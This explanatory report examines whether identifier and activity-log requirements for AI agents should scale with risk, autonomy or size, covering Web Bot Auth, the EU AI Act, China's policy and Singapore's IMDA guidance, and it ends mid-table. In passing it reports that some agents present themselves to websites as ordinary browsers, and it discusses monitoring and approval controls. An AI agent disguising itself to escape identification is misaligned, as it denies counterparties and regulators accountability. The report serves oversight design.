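# Scaling identifier and record-keeping requirements for AI agents to their autonomy and the stakes of their actions

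## What agent identifiers and activity records are, and what can be scaled

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act towards a goal with limited human supervision. For example, an agent can log in to a supermarket's website and place an order, while a chatbot would just write the shopping list. As agents have spread, researchers and regulators have proposed requiring whoever runs them to give each agent an identifier, so that others can tell what they are dealing with, and to keep a record of what it does. Meeting either requirement costs money and can expose the private life of the agent's user. Many proposals therefore scale the requirements, demanding more when an agent acts more independently, could do more harm or belongs to a larger operation, and exempting low-risk personal use. Other proposals apply the same requirements to every agent or mandate nothing.

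### An agent and the parties around it

OpenAI released its first agent in January 2025. It typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser much as a person would, and its tasks included ordering groceries, reserving restaurant tables and booking flights (Kolt, 2025, *Governing AI Agents*). No sharp line separates such a system from other software. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, required among other criteria that a product reliably make at least three tool calls on its own.

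A tool call is an agent's single use of an outside program or service, such as sending an email or making a payment. It is the point at which the agent's plan first affects somebody else's system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), therefore treats the tool call as the basic unit for deciding what an agent may do.

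Several parties are involved in each tool call. The developer builds the AI system. The deployer runs an agent and offers it to users. It may be a different organisation from the developer, as when Microsoft put OpenAI's models into its own products. The user gives the agent its instructions, and a compute provider supplies the hardware. The counterparty is the person or service that the agent deals with, such as a shop, a bank or a website.

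These parties see very different amounts of an agent's activity. A deployer can in principle see everything that goes into and comes out of the agent, because it runs on the deployer's systems. A shop sees only the requests it receives. A compute provider may notice little beyond a customer's heavy use of its machines. Some users have no deployer because they download a model and run the agent on their own computer. "Operator" here therefore means whoever must meet a requirement, whether a deployer or a user running an agent directly.

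### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines "visibility" as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how. This information can support accountability after an incident and reveal harms that show up only in aggregate. For example, if many companies let agents screen job applicants, a bias in those agents may escape notice until someone compares hiring across the companies. The paper assesses three ways of getting this information but does not call for mandating them now.

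An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's outputs or requests that shows an agent is acting or identifies which one. It could be a watermark on an image or a line in a web request's header, which carries technical information about the request. Unlike ordinary watermarks, identifiers also cover tool calls. A regulator with reports of a financial scam could use the identifier on the suspicious transactions to find the agent's deployer and ask them to investigate or shut the agent down.

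Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's activity as it happens, usually with software, and stepping in when something looks wrong. A deployer might pause an unusually large payment until the user confirms it, much as banks hold suspicious card transactions. Monitoring works best for clear rules, such as spending caps, and poorly for harms that nobody can recognise immediately. A deployer can monitor an agent without storing anything, just as a filter can delete an abusive message without anyone keeping the conversation. Monitoring alone therefore does not satisfy a visibility requirement, which is a duty to attach an identifier to an agent or to keep records of what it does.

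Activity logs are stored records of some of an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Investigators can use them to trace a bad outcome to a user's choice or to a malfunction. Both deployers and counterparties can keep logs. The deployer's log is better for understanding why the agent behaved as it did, and the counterparty's is better for understanding what the agent did to the service.

Identifiers and logs are more useful together than apart. A shop needs an agent's identifier to know which deployer to ask, and the deployer needs a log to look up what the agent did.

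### What a rule can make lighter or heavier

A rule-maker who follows Chan and colleagues faces seven choices, each with lighter and heavier settings.

| Choice | A light setting | A heavy setting |
|---|---|---|
| Which outputs carry the identifier | Purchases and other significant actions | Every output and request |
| How specific it is | "An AI agent is acting" | This particular running agent |
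| Who can see it | The counterparty | Also banks, regulators and other agents |
| What the attached agent card contains | A few facts about the system | The system, its goal, its permissions and its user |
| How detailed the log is | Summaries or samples | Every input, output and tool call |
| How long the log is kept | Days | Well past the agent's own lifetime |
| Who may read the log, and how much | Statistics only | Full records that name the user |

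The agent card is further information that an operator can attach to an identifier. Chan and colleagues list possible contents: past incidents and test results for the underlying system, the tools the agent can reach, how many people it could affect and how severely, how easily a human can oversee it, and who its user and developers are. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, provides for a much shorter card with an identity, a purpose, expected request rates and cryptographic keys.

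Identifiers can vary in specificity, from showing only that something is an agent to singling out a particular one. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, distinguishes the identity of a piece of software from that of one running copy, and asks which a service needs when an agent hands part of its task to a sub-agent it has started. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a system that would let websites separate wanted from unwanted automated traffic without tying a request to a specific sender. Other engineers are making identification more specific. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that sites can now act on a single account behind a shared agent using a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that stands for the account.

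More extensive identification and record-keeping reduce the user's privacy. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A full log of the agent's inputs would contain all of these details, while an airline would learn few of them from an ordinary visit to its website.

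The seven choices can also be made independently, so "heavier" can mean several things, and two people who both favour scaling may have quite different rules in mind. One rule could put a bare "this is an agent" mark on everything and require logs only for payments. Another could require detailed logs from every deployer but let people read them only if they show a need.

They may also disagree about what the requirements should scale with. There are three main candidates:

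- **The risk of the activity.** This depends heavily on the stakes: how much harm an action could do, given its size, its reach and whether anyone can undo it. Chan and colleagues lean this way, both on how comprehensive an agent card should be and on how much data anyone should collect about an agent at all.
- **Autonomy**, the extent to which an agent operates without its user's involvement.
- **The size of the operation**, which a regulator could count in agents, transactions, customers or money.

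Whichever quantity a rule uses, it will usually sort agents or actions into tiers, each with its own visibility requirements. The threshold is the value at which stricter requirements begin. For example, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees US derivatives markets, collects identifying information on traders whose transactions exceed a set threshold, so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers.

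### Three cases

Three invented cases make the differences easier to see.

1. A household's agent buys 40 euros of groceries from a supermarket.
2. A firm's agent pays suppliers' invoices of up to 20,000 euros.
3. One operator runs 500 agents, each of which places small orders.

A single action by the invoice agent has much higher stakes than one by the grocery agent. A mistaken grocery order costs a family at most 40 euros, which the shop may well refund. A 20,000-euro payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover.

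Ranking the two agents by autonomy can reverse that order. The firm might have an employee approve every invoice, while the family lets its agent restock the fridge without approval. Existing products also differ in autonomy. Staufer and colleagues found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout, whereas Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, runs on its own once started.

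The 500 agents stand out by size. If each order is also worth 40 euros, one round of orders comes to 20,000 euros, the same as the firm's largest invoice. But a shop that receives one of those orders can't tell it from the family's groceries. A rule with a threshold of 1,000 euros per order would catch the big invoices and miss all 500 agents. An operator could deliberately avoid the rule by dividing one large activity into parts that each fall below the threshold. This is called splitting, and the usual remedy is an aggregation rule, which adds up related activity before comparing it with the threshold. The operator may also be innocent and have 500 customers who each want a small order.

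If a family uses a company's shopping agent, the company is the operator and can routinely keep logs. But if a family member runs the agent on a laptop at home, that person is the operator, and any duty to store and produce records falls on them.

### How far identifiers and logs are in use

At the end of 2025, most AI agents did little to identify themselves. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Seven had published stable technical details that websites could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, which makes their traffic look like a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. The survey relied on public documentation and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents, so some may do more to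 identify themselves than it recorded.

Signing has spread since then, mostly through a protocol called Web Bot Auth. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a fixed web address, and the agent signs each request with the operator's matching private key. The website fetches the public key to check the signature. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, proposed the protocol in May 2025, and the IETF adopted it as a working-group draft on 1 September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). By then Google was signing some of its agent's requests, Amazon's agent service was signing its browser traffic, and Visa and Mastercard had agent payment schemes built on the same protocol.

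Identifiers are still rare where they would matter most. Muse, Meta's personal agent, browses and shops for people from cloud servers, and it did not identify itself until the autumn of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that a researcher at DataDome, a company that helps websites manage automated traffic, saw Meta begin signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October, but only a relatively small number carry a signature. Yet Muse sends most of the AI agent requests that one security firm sees, according to Southern (2026), in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*. Most agent requests in that firm's one-month sample went to product and search pages rather than to checkout. If the pattern holds elsewhere, most agent traffic is browsing, and a rule based on stakes would place almost no requirements on it.

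According to the Web Bot Auth draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a valid signature shows only that someone who holds a key published at a certain address signed the request. It does not reveal who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the purchase. Signing is voluntary, and an operator can abandon one address and set up another. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, warns that agents working inside a customer's own browser or app may look exactly like the customer.

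Logging is less developed. In the survey by Staufer and colleagues, ten agents gave detailed traces of their actions and six showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a usage limit. An investigator can use a detailed trace shown on the user's screen only if someone stores it.

Common standards for such records barely exist. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) asked the IETF in May for a session on the problem. The IETF declined in July, though Flanagan describes a session under the same name at its later meeting in San Francisco. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), an individual proposal at the IETF, aims for records from which an auditor could reconstruct the whole chain from a user's intention to the final action, including who delegated what to whom. Surapani and colleagues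 looked for systems in which people can trace each consequential action to a human, confine it to what that human delegated and contest it afterwards, and found few documented deployments that reliably do all three.

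## The case for matching requirements to the risk of the activity

Chan and colleagues argue that the more harm an agent's activity could do, the more information about it may be worth collecting. This applies to logs as well as agent cards. A regulator could make a deployer record everything an agent does in a high-risk setting and accept less detail elsewhere. Risk here combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The firm's agent that pays 20,000-euro invoices would therefore face heavier requirements than the family's grocery agent, even if both ran on the same AI model.

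### Why not record everything?

The case for scaling requirements to risk depends on the drawbacks of collecting information. Chan and colleagues name three: expense, lost privacy and the effort of analysis. Without these drawbacks, the best rule would be to keep every record, because no one knows in advance which ones an investigator will need.

Writing a log is fairly cheap. Kolt points out that developers can design agents, unlike people, to record their own activities automatically and in detail. Checking what an agent does costs more. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from December 2023, warned that using the same AI model to check everything an agent writes could double the cost of running the agent. That would tempt deployers competing on price to check less.

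Privacy is the stronger reason to match requirements to risk. When an agent shops, writes and books appointments for someone, a record of its actions is close to a record of that person's life. Users' interactions with the outside world also pass through the agent's deployer, which can make agents easier to monitor than people. Chan and colleagues worry that governments or deployers could abuse this position, and conclude that data collection should be proportionate to the risk. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* raises the same concern about governments seeking access to data held by AI firms. Businesses also value confidentiality. By 2024 some cloud providers were offering certain customers AI models without logging, although Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours.

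Identifiers can reduce privacy even if nobody keeps a log. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) examines ways to bind an agent to a legally identifiable person or company. A shop may be more willing to deal with such an agent because it knows whom to pursue if something goes wrong, much as identity checks on drivers reassure ride-hailing passengers. But losing anonymity can endanger victims of doxxing and deter whistleblowers. *Private Again* (2026) points out that a retailer can't discriminate against a buyer it knows nothing about. An agent can keep its user anonymous by browsing for them, paying with a single-use card and having the goods sent to an anonymised address. But the lack of records also makes discrimination harder to prove.

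Privacy doesn't always favour scaling requirements with risk, though. Many medical and financial tasks are both risky and full of sensitive data, so requiring full logs for them creates the records that would do the most damage if leaked. Chan and colleagues would limit this danger by restricting access, so that investigators might see records that name a user only after showing a compelling need or persuading an independent adjudicator. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) disputes the assumption that accountability requires identifiable users, and presents China's national identity layer for agents as an alternative that already exists. Such safeguards weaken the privacy case for collecting less to the extent that they work.

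Someone also has to review the records. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that agents act at machine speed and that organisations struggle to learn anything from the huge logs that result. It advises them to prioritise monitoring high-risk activities, such as database updates and financial transactions. This is a good reason to review records selectively, but a weak reason to keep fewer of them, since a firm can store every record and examine only those for payments.

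### Which activities count as risky

Chan and colleagues give several examples of activities that might deserve closer attention, and they attach different measures to them.

| Activity | Suggested measure |
|---|---|
| Financial trading | Monitoring at least as strict as for human traders |
| Purchases made for a user | An identifier |
| Requests for computing power above some amount | An identifier |
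| Transactions above some amount | A real-time alert, and perhaps a pause until the user confirms |
| Use of scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals | An identifier as a condition of access |

They don't specify either amount. The list also isn't a strict ranking by harm, because an identifier on every purchase would cover a 40-euro grocery order. They favor watching large transactions, even though a large payment is harmless in itself, because an agent with more influence does more damage if it fails.

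When people run agents without a deployer, the services those agents use would have to require identifiers. But if every useful website rejected agents that didn't come from an approved deployer, users would have to accept the approved deployers' terms, including any excessive logging. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest requiring identifiers for fewer tools, starting with dangerous ones, as in the laboratory example.

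For the same reason, they suggest that visibility into business use may matter more than into personal use. A law could apply only to certain businesses, such as those above a certain size, a threshold that some people support. The line between business and personal use is only a rough guide to risk, because individuals can also use agents to commit fraud from home.

Chan and colleagues want more research into how the measures would work and how to limit their side effects, rather than immediate mandates. They also suggest voluntary standards to learn where the measures are worthwhile before anyone writes them into law. They concede that malicious users are unlikely to volunteer.

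The OpenAI paper had already proposed something similar for identifiers. It would keep them optional and allow anonymity in many circumstances, but in high-stakes interactions, such as those involving private data or financial transactions, the counterparty could refuse to proceed without one. This leaves much of the decision about when to require an identifier to shops and banks, which know what they stand to lose. It doesn't protect people who never deal with the agent. If a criminal uses an agent to develop a hacking tool, the eventual victim has no chance to ask for an identifier.

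### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose a regulator can choose between three levels of logging for each activity. A light log costs 1 and makes 30% of any harm traceable to whoever caused it. A medium log costs 4 and makes 60% traceable, and a full log costs 10 and makes 80% traceable. The costs include lost privacy as well as money. If the benefit of a log is the amount of harm it makes traceable, then

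net value = share traceable × expected harm − cost.

| Expected harm | Light log | Medium log | Full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | **0.5** | −1 | −6 |
| 20 | 5 | **8** | 6 |
| 50 | 14 | 26 | **30** |

The best choice, in bold, is a heavier log when the expected harm is greater. Moving from a medium log to a full one costs 6 more and traces another 20% of the harm, so it is worthwhile only if the expected harm is above 30. Moving from a light log to a medium one is worthwhile above 10. Below about 3.3, even a light log costs more than it is worth, so the same arithmetic supports exempting trivial activities.

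The advantage of scaling over a uniform rule depends on the mix of activities. Take 100 activities, of which 90 have an expected harm of 5, eight have 20 and two have 50. Giving each activity the log that suits it best yields a total net benefit of 169. Using light logs for everything yields 113, medium logs 26 and full logs −432, because full logs burden the 90 small activities far out of proportion to their harm. If there were equal numbers of each kind, medium logs for everything would achieve about 86% of the net benefit of scaling. The case for scaling is therefore strongest if most agent activity is low-risk. The security firm's traffic sample, which was mostly browsing, suggests that it may be.

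The example also leaves out the cost of sorting activities into tiers. In the mix of 100 activities, scaling the requirements beats keeping light logs for everything by 56, or 0.56 per activity. If sorting costs more than that per activity, keeping light logs for everything is better.

Counting all traceable harm as a benefit overstates the value of logs, since tracing a fraud doesn't return the money. Tracing helps only to the extent that it leads to compensation, deters others or shows how to prevent a repeat. If the benefit were half the traceable harm, the three thresholds would double to about 6.7, 20 and 60. Activities with an expected harm of 5 would then need no log, but riskier activities would still warrant heavier logs.

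Reducing the cost of logging would change the tiers more. If automatic recording and better privacy protection cut the cost of a full log from 10 to 6, full logs would be best for any expected harm above 10, and the medium tier would disappear.

### Estimating harm before there are records

The calculation assumes that expected harm is known, but a regulator must estimate it before an agent starts work, when there are no records of what that agent does. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that regulation generally assumes people can predict the risks of their own activities, and that agents undermine this assumption. A user sets the goal but the agent chooses the means, which may include calling on other agents that the user knows nothing about. Knowledge of the risks is also split between developers, who know their models' weaknesses but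 not how customers will use the models, and the businesses using an agent, which know the task but may not know the weaknesses.

This objection is serious, but supporters of scaling can reasonably reply that they only need to know what an agent is able to do, not predict exactly what it will do. IMDA's guidance lists features that an organisation can check before deployment, such as whether an agent can change data or only read it, and how easily its changes can be reversed. An agent that can't make payments won't send 20,000 euros to a fraudster, however strangely it behaves. It is harder to measure how well such features predict actual harm.

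The estimate can also be rough. In the example, any figure between 10 and 30 leads to a medium log, so a regulator who guesses 12 when the truth is 28 loses nothing. Larger errors do matter. A regulator who treats an expected harm of 50 as 5 chooses a light log instead of a full one and loses 16, while the opposite error loses 6.5. With these numbers, it makes sense to err towards heavier logging if a high-risk activity is about as likely as a low-risk one. Doing so for every activity would bring back the waste of the uniform full log.

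A third reply is to start with voluntary standards, which would produce some of the missing records, and let regulators adjust the tiers as evidence comes in. But the operators who volunteer may be unusually careful, which would make their activities look safer than they generally are. Another option is to require a minimal log from everyone and more records where the risk is higher. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) proposes a version of this, but it would mean giving up the exemption for low-risk use.

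### Harm that is delayed or diffuse

A rule applied to one action at a time can also miss harm that builds up slowly or across many users. When an agent's hiring is biased, for example, each screening looks routine. If the same agent also evaluates the people it hired, as Chan and colleagues imagine, the bias could become entrenched before anyone notices it.

Suppose one such activity in the worked example has a visible expected harm of 2, so the rule requires no log. Suppose it also contributes 10 to a harm that shows up only when someone compares many companies. Its true expected harm is then 12, and a medium log would have been worth 3.2. That benefit is lost each time the activity occurs, and nobody finds out because there are no logs to compare.

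The simplest remedy is to classify whole fields, such as hiring, as high-risk even when each decision looks minor. This works for harms that people already suspect.

For other harms, a regulator could require logs from a random sample of low-risk activities. Keeping medium logs for one in 50 would cost an average of 0.08 per activity, less than a tenth of the cost of keeping light logs for all of them. The regulator could use the sample to detect that agents are rejecting a certain group of applicants, but the sample probably wouldn't include the record a particular applicant needs to challenge a rejection.

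Delayed harm is harder to deal with. Chan and colleagues note that logs may have to be kept long after the agent stops running, because its effects can appear late or the user may start another agent to continue the same job. A regulator must set the retention period before anyone knows how long the harm will take to emerge. Keeping logs for longer also increases the loss of privacy that this approach is meant to limit.

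Estimating risk one agent at a time also misses the risk from many agents acting together. One agent that moves money quickly between accounts may be harmless, but a vast number doing the same could crash a market. Supporters of risk-based rules therefore have to add up related activity, which brings their position close to that of people who would scale requirements with size.

### Later support

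Many publications from 2025 and 2026 appear to endorse requirements that rise with risk, but a good number of them are about human approval. Unlike logging, approval takes a person's time and delays the agent at every step, so it is natural to save it for the actions that matter most. OpenAI's 2023 paper made this point when it recommended giving users a list of the agent's actions as a lighter alternative to approval that could cover more actions.

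In its guidance, IMDA advises organisations to require a human decision before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making payments. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes a more detailed scheme. The agent can look up and summarise information on its own, but it needs an analyst's countersignature for medium-impact actions and a named person's explicit approval for severe actions that are hard to reverse. The log records every prompt and tool call, regardless of the action's impact.

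*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise reserves the possibility of human review for high-impact cases, but it classes complete activity logs and a persistent identifier for each agent as foundational controls. IMDA also recommends a unique identity for every agent. Its May update to the guidance added logging and monitoring to the core components of an agent, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI* (2026). These sources mainly address organisations, whose records are less personal than a family's. They therefore don't refute the case for sparing households, but they don't support lighter logs either.

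Other work does scale identifiers or logs. *How to Count AIs* (2026) would require agents to register and present credentials when they take economically significant actions, and require businesses to check those credentials. An agent shopping online would therefore face new checks that a person doing their own shopping would not. The paper also offers a lighter version that could apply only to high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. That version would cover a bank's agent but probably not one that buys groceries.

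Of Chan and colleagues' examples, finance has received the most attention. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed a framework for financial agents that covers checks before an agent acts and the records to keep afterwards. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says the framework is not regulatory guidance and creates no supervisory expectations.

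*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports firmer obligations in lending than in unregulated uses, where operators keep logs for their own purposes, such as fixing faults. When an agent's action affects a credit decision, the records must let the lender reconstruct the main reasons in a form it can disclose to the customer. If several agents share the work, a list of calls to the AI model doesn't show which documents contributed which factors to the outcome, so the engineers had to record what the agents passed to one another. A higher tier may therefore require a different kind of record rather than more of the same log.

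## How the EU, China and Singapore sort agents by risk

The European Union, China and Singapore each ask more of riskier AI systems, but they judge risk differently. The EU looks at the purpose a system serves, China at the sector an agent works in, and Singapore at what a particular agent can do and how likely it is to go wrong. Only the EU's document is a law, and its logging rules don't apply until December 2027. China's is a policy document, and Singapore's is voluntary guidance for organisations.

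### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 has no separate category for agents. It covers AI systems in general and reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" ones. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or because an annex to the act lists its intended use. The listed uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

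The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, even though each screening decision may look minor. The Act judges risk by potential harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, so a large sum of money doesn't make a system high-risk by itself. For example, the list includes assessing whether a person can repay a loan but not paying a company's bills.

Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. A company that offers its own shopping agent to the public would normally be a provider. The act uses "deployer" for a professional user, such as an employer that buys a hiring agent. This report uses "business user" instead, to avoid confusion with a company that runs an agent for others.

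The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The log only has to capture events that help people spot dangerous situations, follow the system's performance after its release and oversee its operation. The act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. These include the start and end of each use and the input that produced a match.

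Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and business users must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months could be too short to detect biased hiring, which may become apparent only after several rounds of recruitment. Bodies that enforce equality law can request records through the national authority that enforces the act, and that authority can obtain them from the provider or the business user.

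The provider of a system with a listed use must also register it in an EU database before release (Article 49), though systems for critical infrastructure go in national registers instead. An entry identifies a product rather than a running agent, so a regulator could use it to find the maker of a hiring agent, but a shop couldn't use it to identify the agent that placed an order.

The act's nearest equivalent to an agent identifier is in Article 50, which applies at every level of risk. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This duty would cover an agent that phones a supermarket to ask about a delivery, but it doesn't seem to cover one that orders through the supermarket's website, because that agent deals only with software. It also wouldn't stop an agent from presenting itself to websites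 as an ordinary Chrome browser, as six agents in the survey by Staufer and colleagues did.

Article 2(10) of the EU AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of deployers. A family using a shopping agent doesn't have to keep logs, but the company that provides the agent still has its own duties. It is less clear whether people who build agents for their own use are exempt, because they may count as providers, and the exemption doesn't mention providers' duties. On a literal reading, a parent who builds an agent to shortlist nannies could be the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, though a regulator seems unlikely to pursue the case.

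### When the EU's duties begin

The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on listed uses. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Duty | Starting date |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
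| Logging and keeping logs, for listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging and keeping logs, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that the delay doesn't affect the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI. The delay doesn't cover Article 49, on registration, either, but it does postpone the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. In practice, providers therefore have little basis for registering anything before December 2027.

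Even after the logging duties begin, a system already on the market stays exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. A company that first sells a hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it without the required logs, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 could not. The effect on agents depends on what counts as a significant change. A developer may replace the AI model inside an agent several times a year, and the amendments don't settle whether that ends the exemption.

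### How a provider can take its own system out of the high-risk class

A listed use doesn't always make a system high-risk. Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that its own system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, if the system does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
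- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- prepares the ground for an assessment that falls under a listed use

A system can't use this route if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating their personal characteristics, such as their performance at work. An agent that converts CVs to a common format could therefore qualify, but one that ranks applicants by their likely job performance could not.

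The provider doesn't need anyone's approval. It writes down its assessment before releasing the system and gives it to regulators if they ask. Regulators can overrule the assessment and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

These conditions suit software with a fixed function better than they suit agents. Suppose an employer asks an agent to "get the applications ready for Monday's meeting". The agent might put them in alphabetical order, which is preparatory work, or move the weakest candidates to the bottom, which influences the outcome. The provider has to classify the system before knowing which the agent will do. The provider could make its classification more reliable by removing the agent's ability to score or reorder candidates, but that would make the agent less useful.

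Providers that use this route must still register, though the EU institutions spent months debating whether to keep that requirement. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed dropping it to reduce paperwork. Providers would still have had to document their assessments, but the public would have had no list of the systems they had declared exempt. The EU's data protection authorities objected in a joint opinion in January 2026, arguing that the change would weaken accountability and encourage unjustified claims of exemption.

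The European Union settled on a shorter entry. Providers must still name the system, describe its purpose and state which of the four conditions it meets, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they have released it. This keeps the most useful part, since a regulator can't ask to see the assessment of a system it doesn't know exists. But researchers and applicants can no longer see why a provider claims an exemption, only that it does. The change seems to save providers little work, because they have to write out their reasons for the assessment anyway.

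The Commission has drafted more detailed guidelines on classifying high-risk systems and on the disclosure duty, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a law firm's summary of the July changes.

### China's tiers and its three kinds of decision

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued *Implementation Opinions*, which, unlike the EU's act, deals specifically with AI agents. An English translation appears in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*.

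Item 11 sorts agents by the field they are used in and their potential impact. In sensitive sectors, which the document doesn't define, and key industries, the cyberspace authorities and relevant industry regulators decide which uses to permit and apply measures such as filing (submitting product details to the government), testing and recalls. In lower-risk fields, such as daily entertainment and office work, the document relies on companies to assess their own compliance and report information, and on platforms and industry bodies to set rules.

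Item 6 instead sorts decisions. It calls for clear boundaries between those that only the user may make, those that an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those that it may make alone. Users keep the right to know what an agent does by itself and the final say over it. The document gives no examples of these classes and doesn't link them to the tiers in item 11, so an office agent in the lighter tier might still need permission to delete files. The right to know implies some record, because users couldn't otherwise find out later what an agent did, but the document doesn't specify what a log must contain or how long to keep it.

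China's plans for identifying agents are broader than the EU's but less definite. Item 4 asks officials to explore registration platforms that would manage agents' digital identities and let people look up their developers, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. Item 7 asks them to explore ways to make agents' behaviour traceable in key settings, possibly with a blockchain. If China builds such a platform, counterparties might be able to look up the agent they are dealing with, which they can't do in the EU database.

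China's *Implementation Opinions* are policy guidance rather than law. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), published on the government's English-language site, calls them "guidelines". In Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), a translated interview, an official of the Cyberspace Administration describes them as a way to carry out "AI+", a national policy to spread the use of AI. The provisions on security and governance set no fines or deadlines, and item 11 ties filing and recalls to existing laws, regulations and standards, so an operator can't be in breach of the *Implementation Opinions* alone.

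They could still lead to binding rules. The document supports mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council's 2026 plan calls for faster progress on AI legislation. China's existing requirements for generative AI, including model filing, apply separately.

The "AI+" policy may also explain the light treatment of everyday uses. It aims for more than 70% adoption of agents, smart devices and similar products by 2027, a target that would be harder to reach if every office assistant needed a government filing.

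### Singapore's risk factors

Singapore launched IMDA's framework for agents in January 2026. The responsible ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as guidance for organisations that deploy agents. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

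IMDA's framework asks each organisation to judge how severe the harm from an agent could be and how likely that harm is. It does not list high-risk uses.

| Features that make harm more severe | Features that make harm more likely |
|---|---|
| Work in which errors are costly | Freedom to choose its own steps |
| Access to sensitive data | Complex tasks |
| Access to outside systems | Exposure to outside systems |
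| Power to change data, or a wide range of tools | Supply by another company that reveals little about it |
| Actions that are hard to undo | Several agents that interact |

Autonomy is one factor in risk here because an agent that plans its own work is less predictable. This differs from scaling requirements directly with autonomy, since a highly autonomous agent could still be low-risk if it can do little damage.

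The framework doesn't assign weights to these features, so it doesn't show whether the grocery agent or the invoice agent is riskier. If the grocery agent wastes 40 euros on one order in 100, its expected loss is 0.40 euros per order. If an employee's checks keep the invoice agent's errors to one in 100,000 payments of 20,000 euros, its expected loss is 0.20 euros per payment, and it is the safer agent. At one error in 10,000 payments, its expected loss is 2 euros, and the grocery agent is safer. An organisation may not know the invoice agent's error rate well enough to know which case applies. It could still reasonably give the invoice agent more attention, because losing 20,000 euros at once is worse for a small firm than losing it over many years.

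The advice on identity doesn't vary with risk. IMDA recommends that organisations give every agent a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Records should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user, and what authority that user had passed on to it. A central catalogue should list all the organisation's agents and their permissions. This advice is far more specific than anything in the EU's act, but it mainly helps an organisation keep track of its own agents and doesn't oblige it to reveal an agent's identity to a shop.

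One case study in the framework shows how a company can turn the risk factors into tiers. Dayos, which sells business automation software, built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
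|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | Resolve the request without an engineer |
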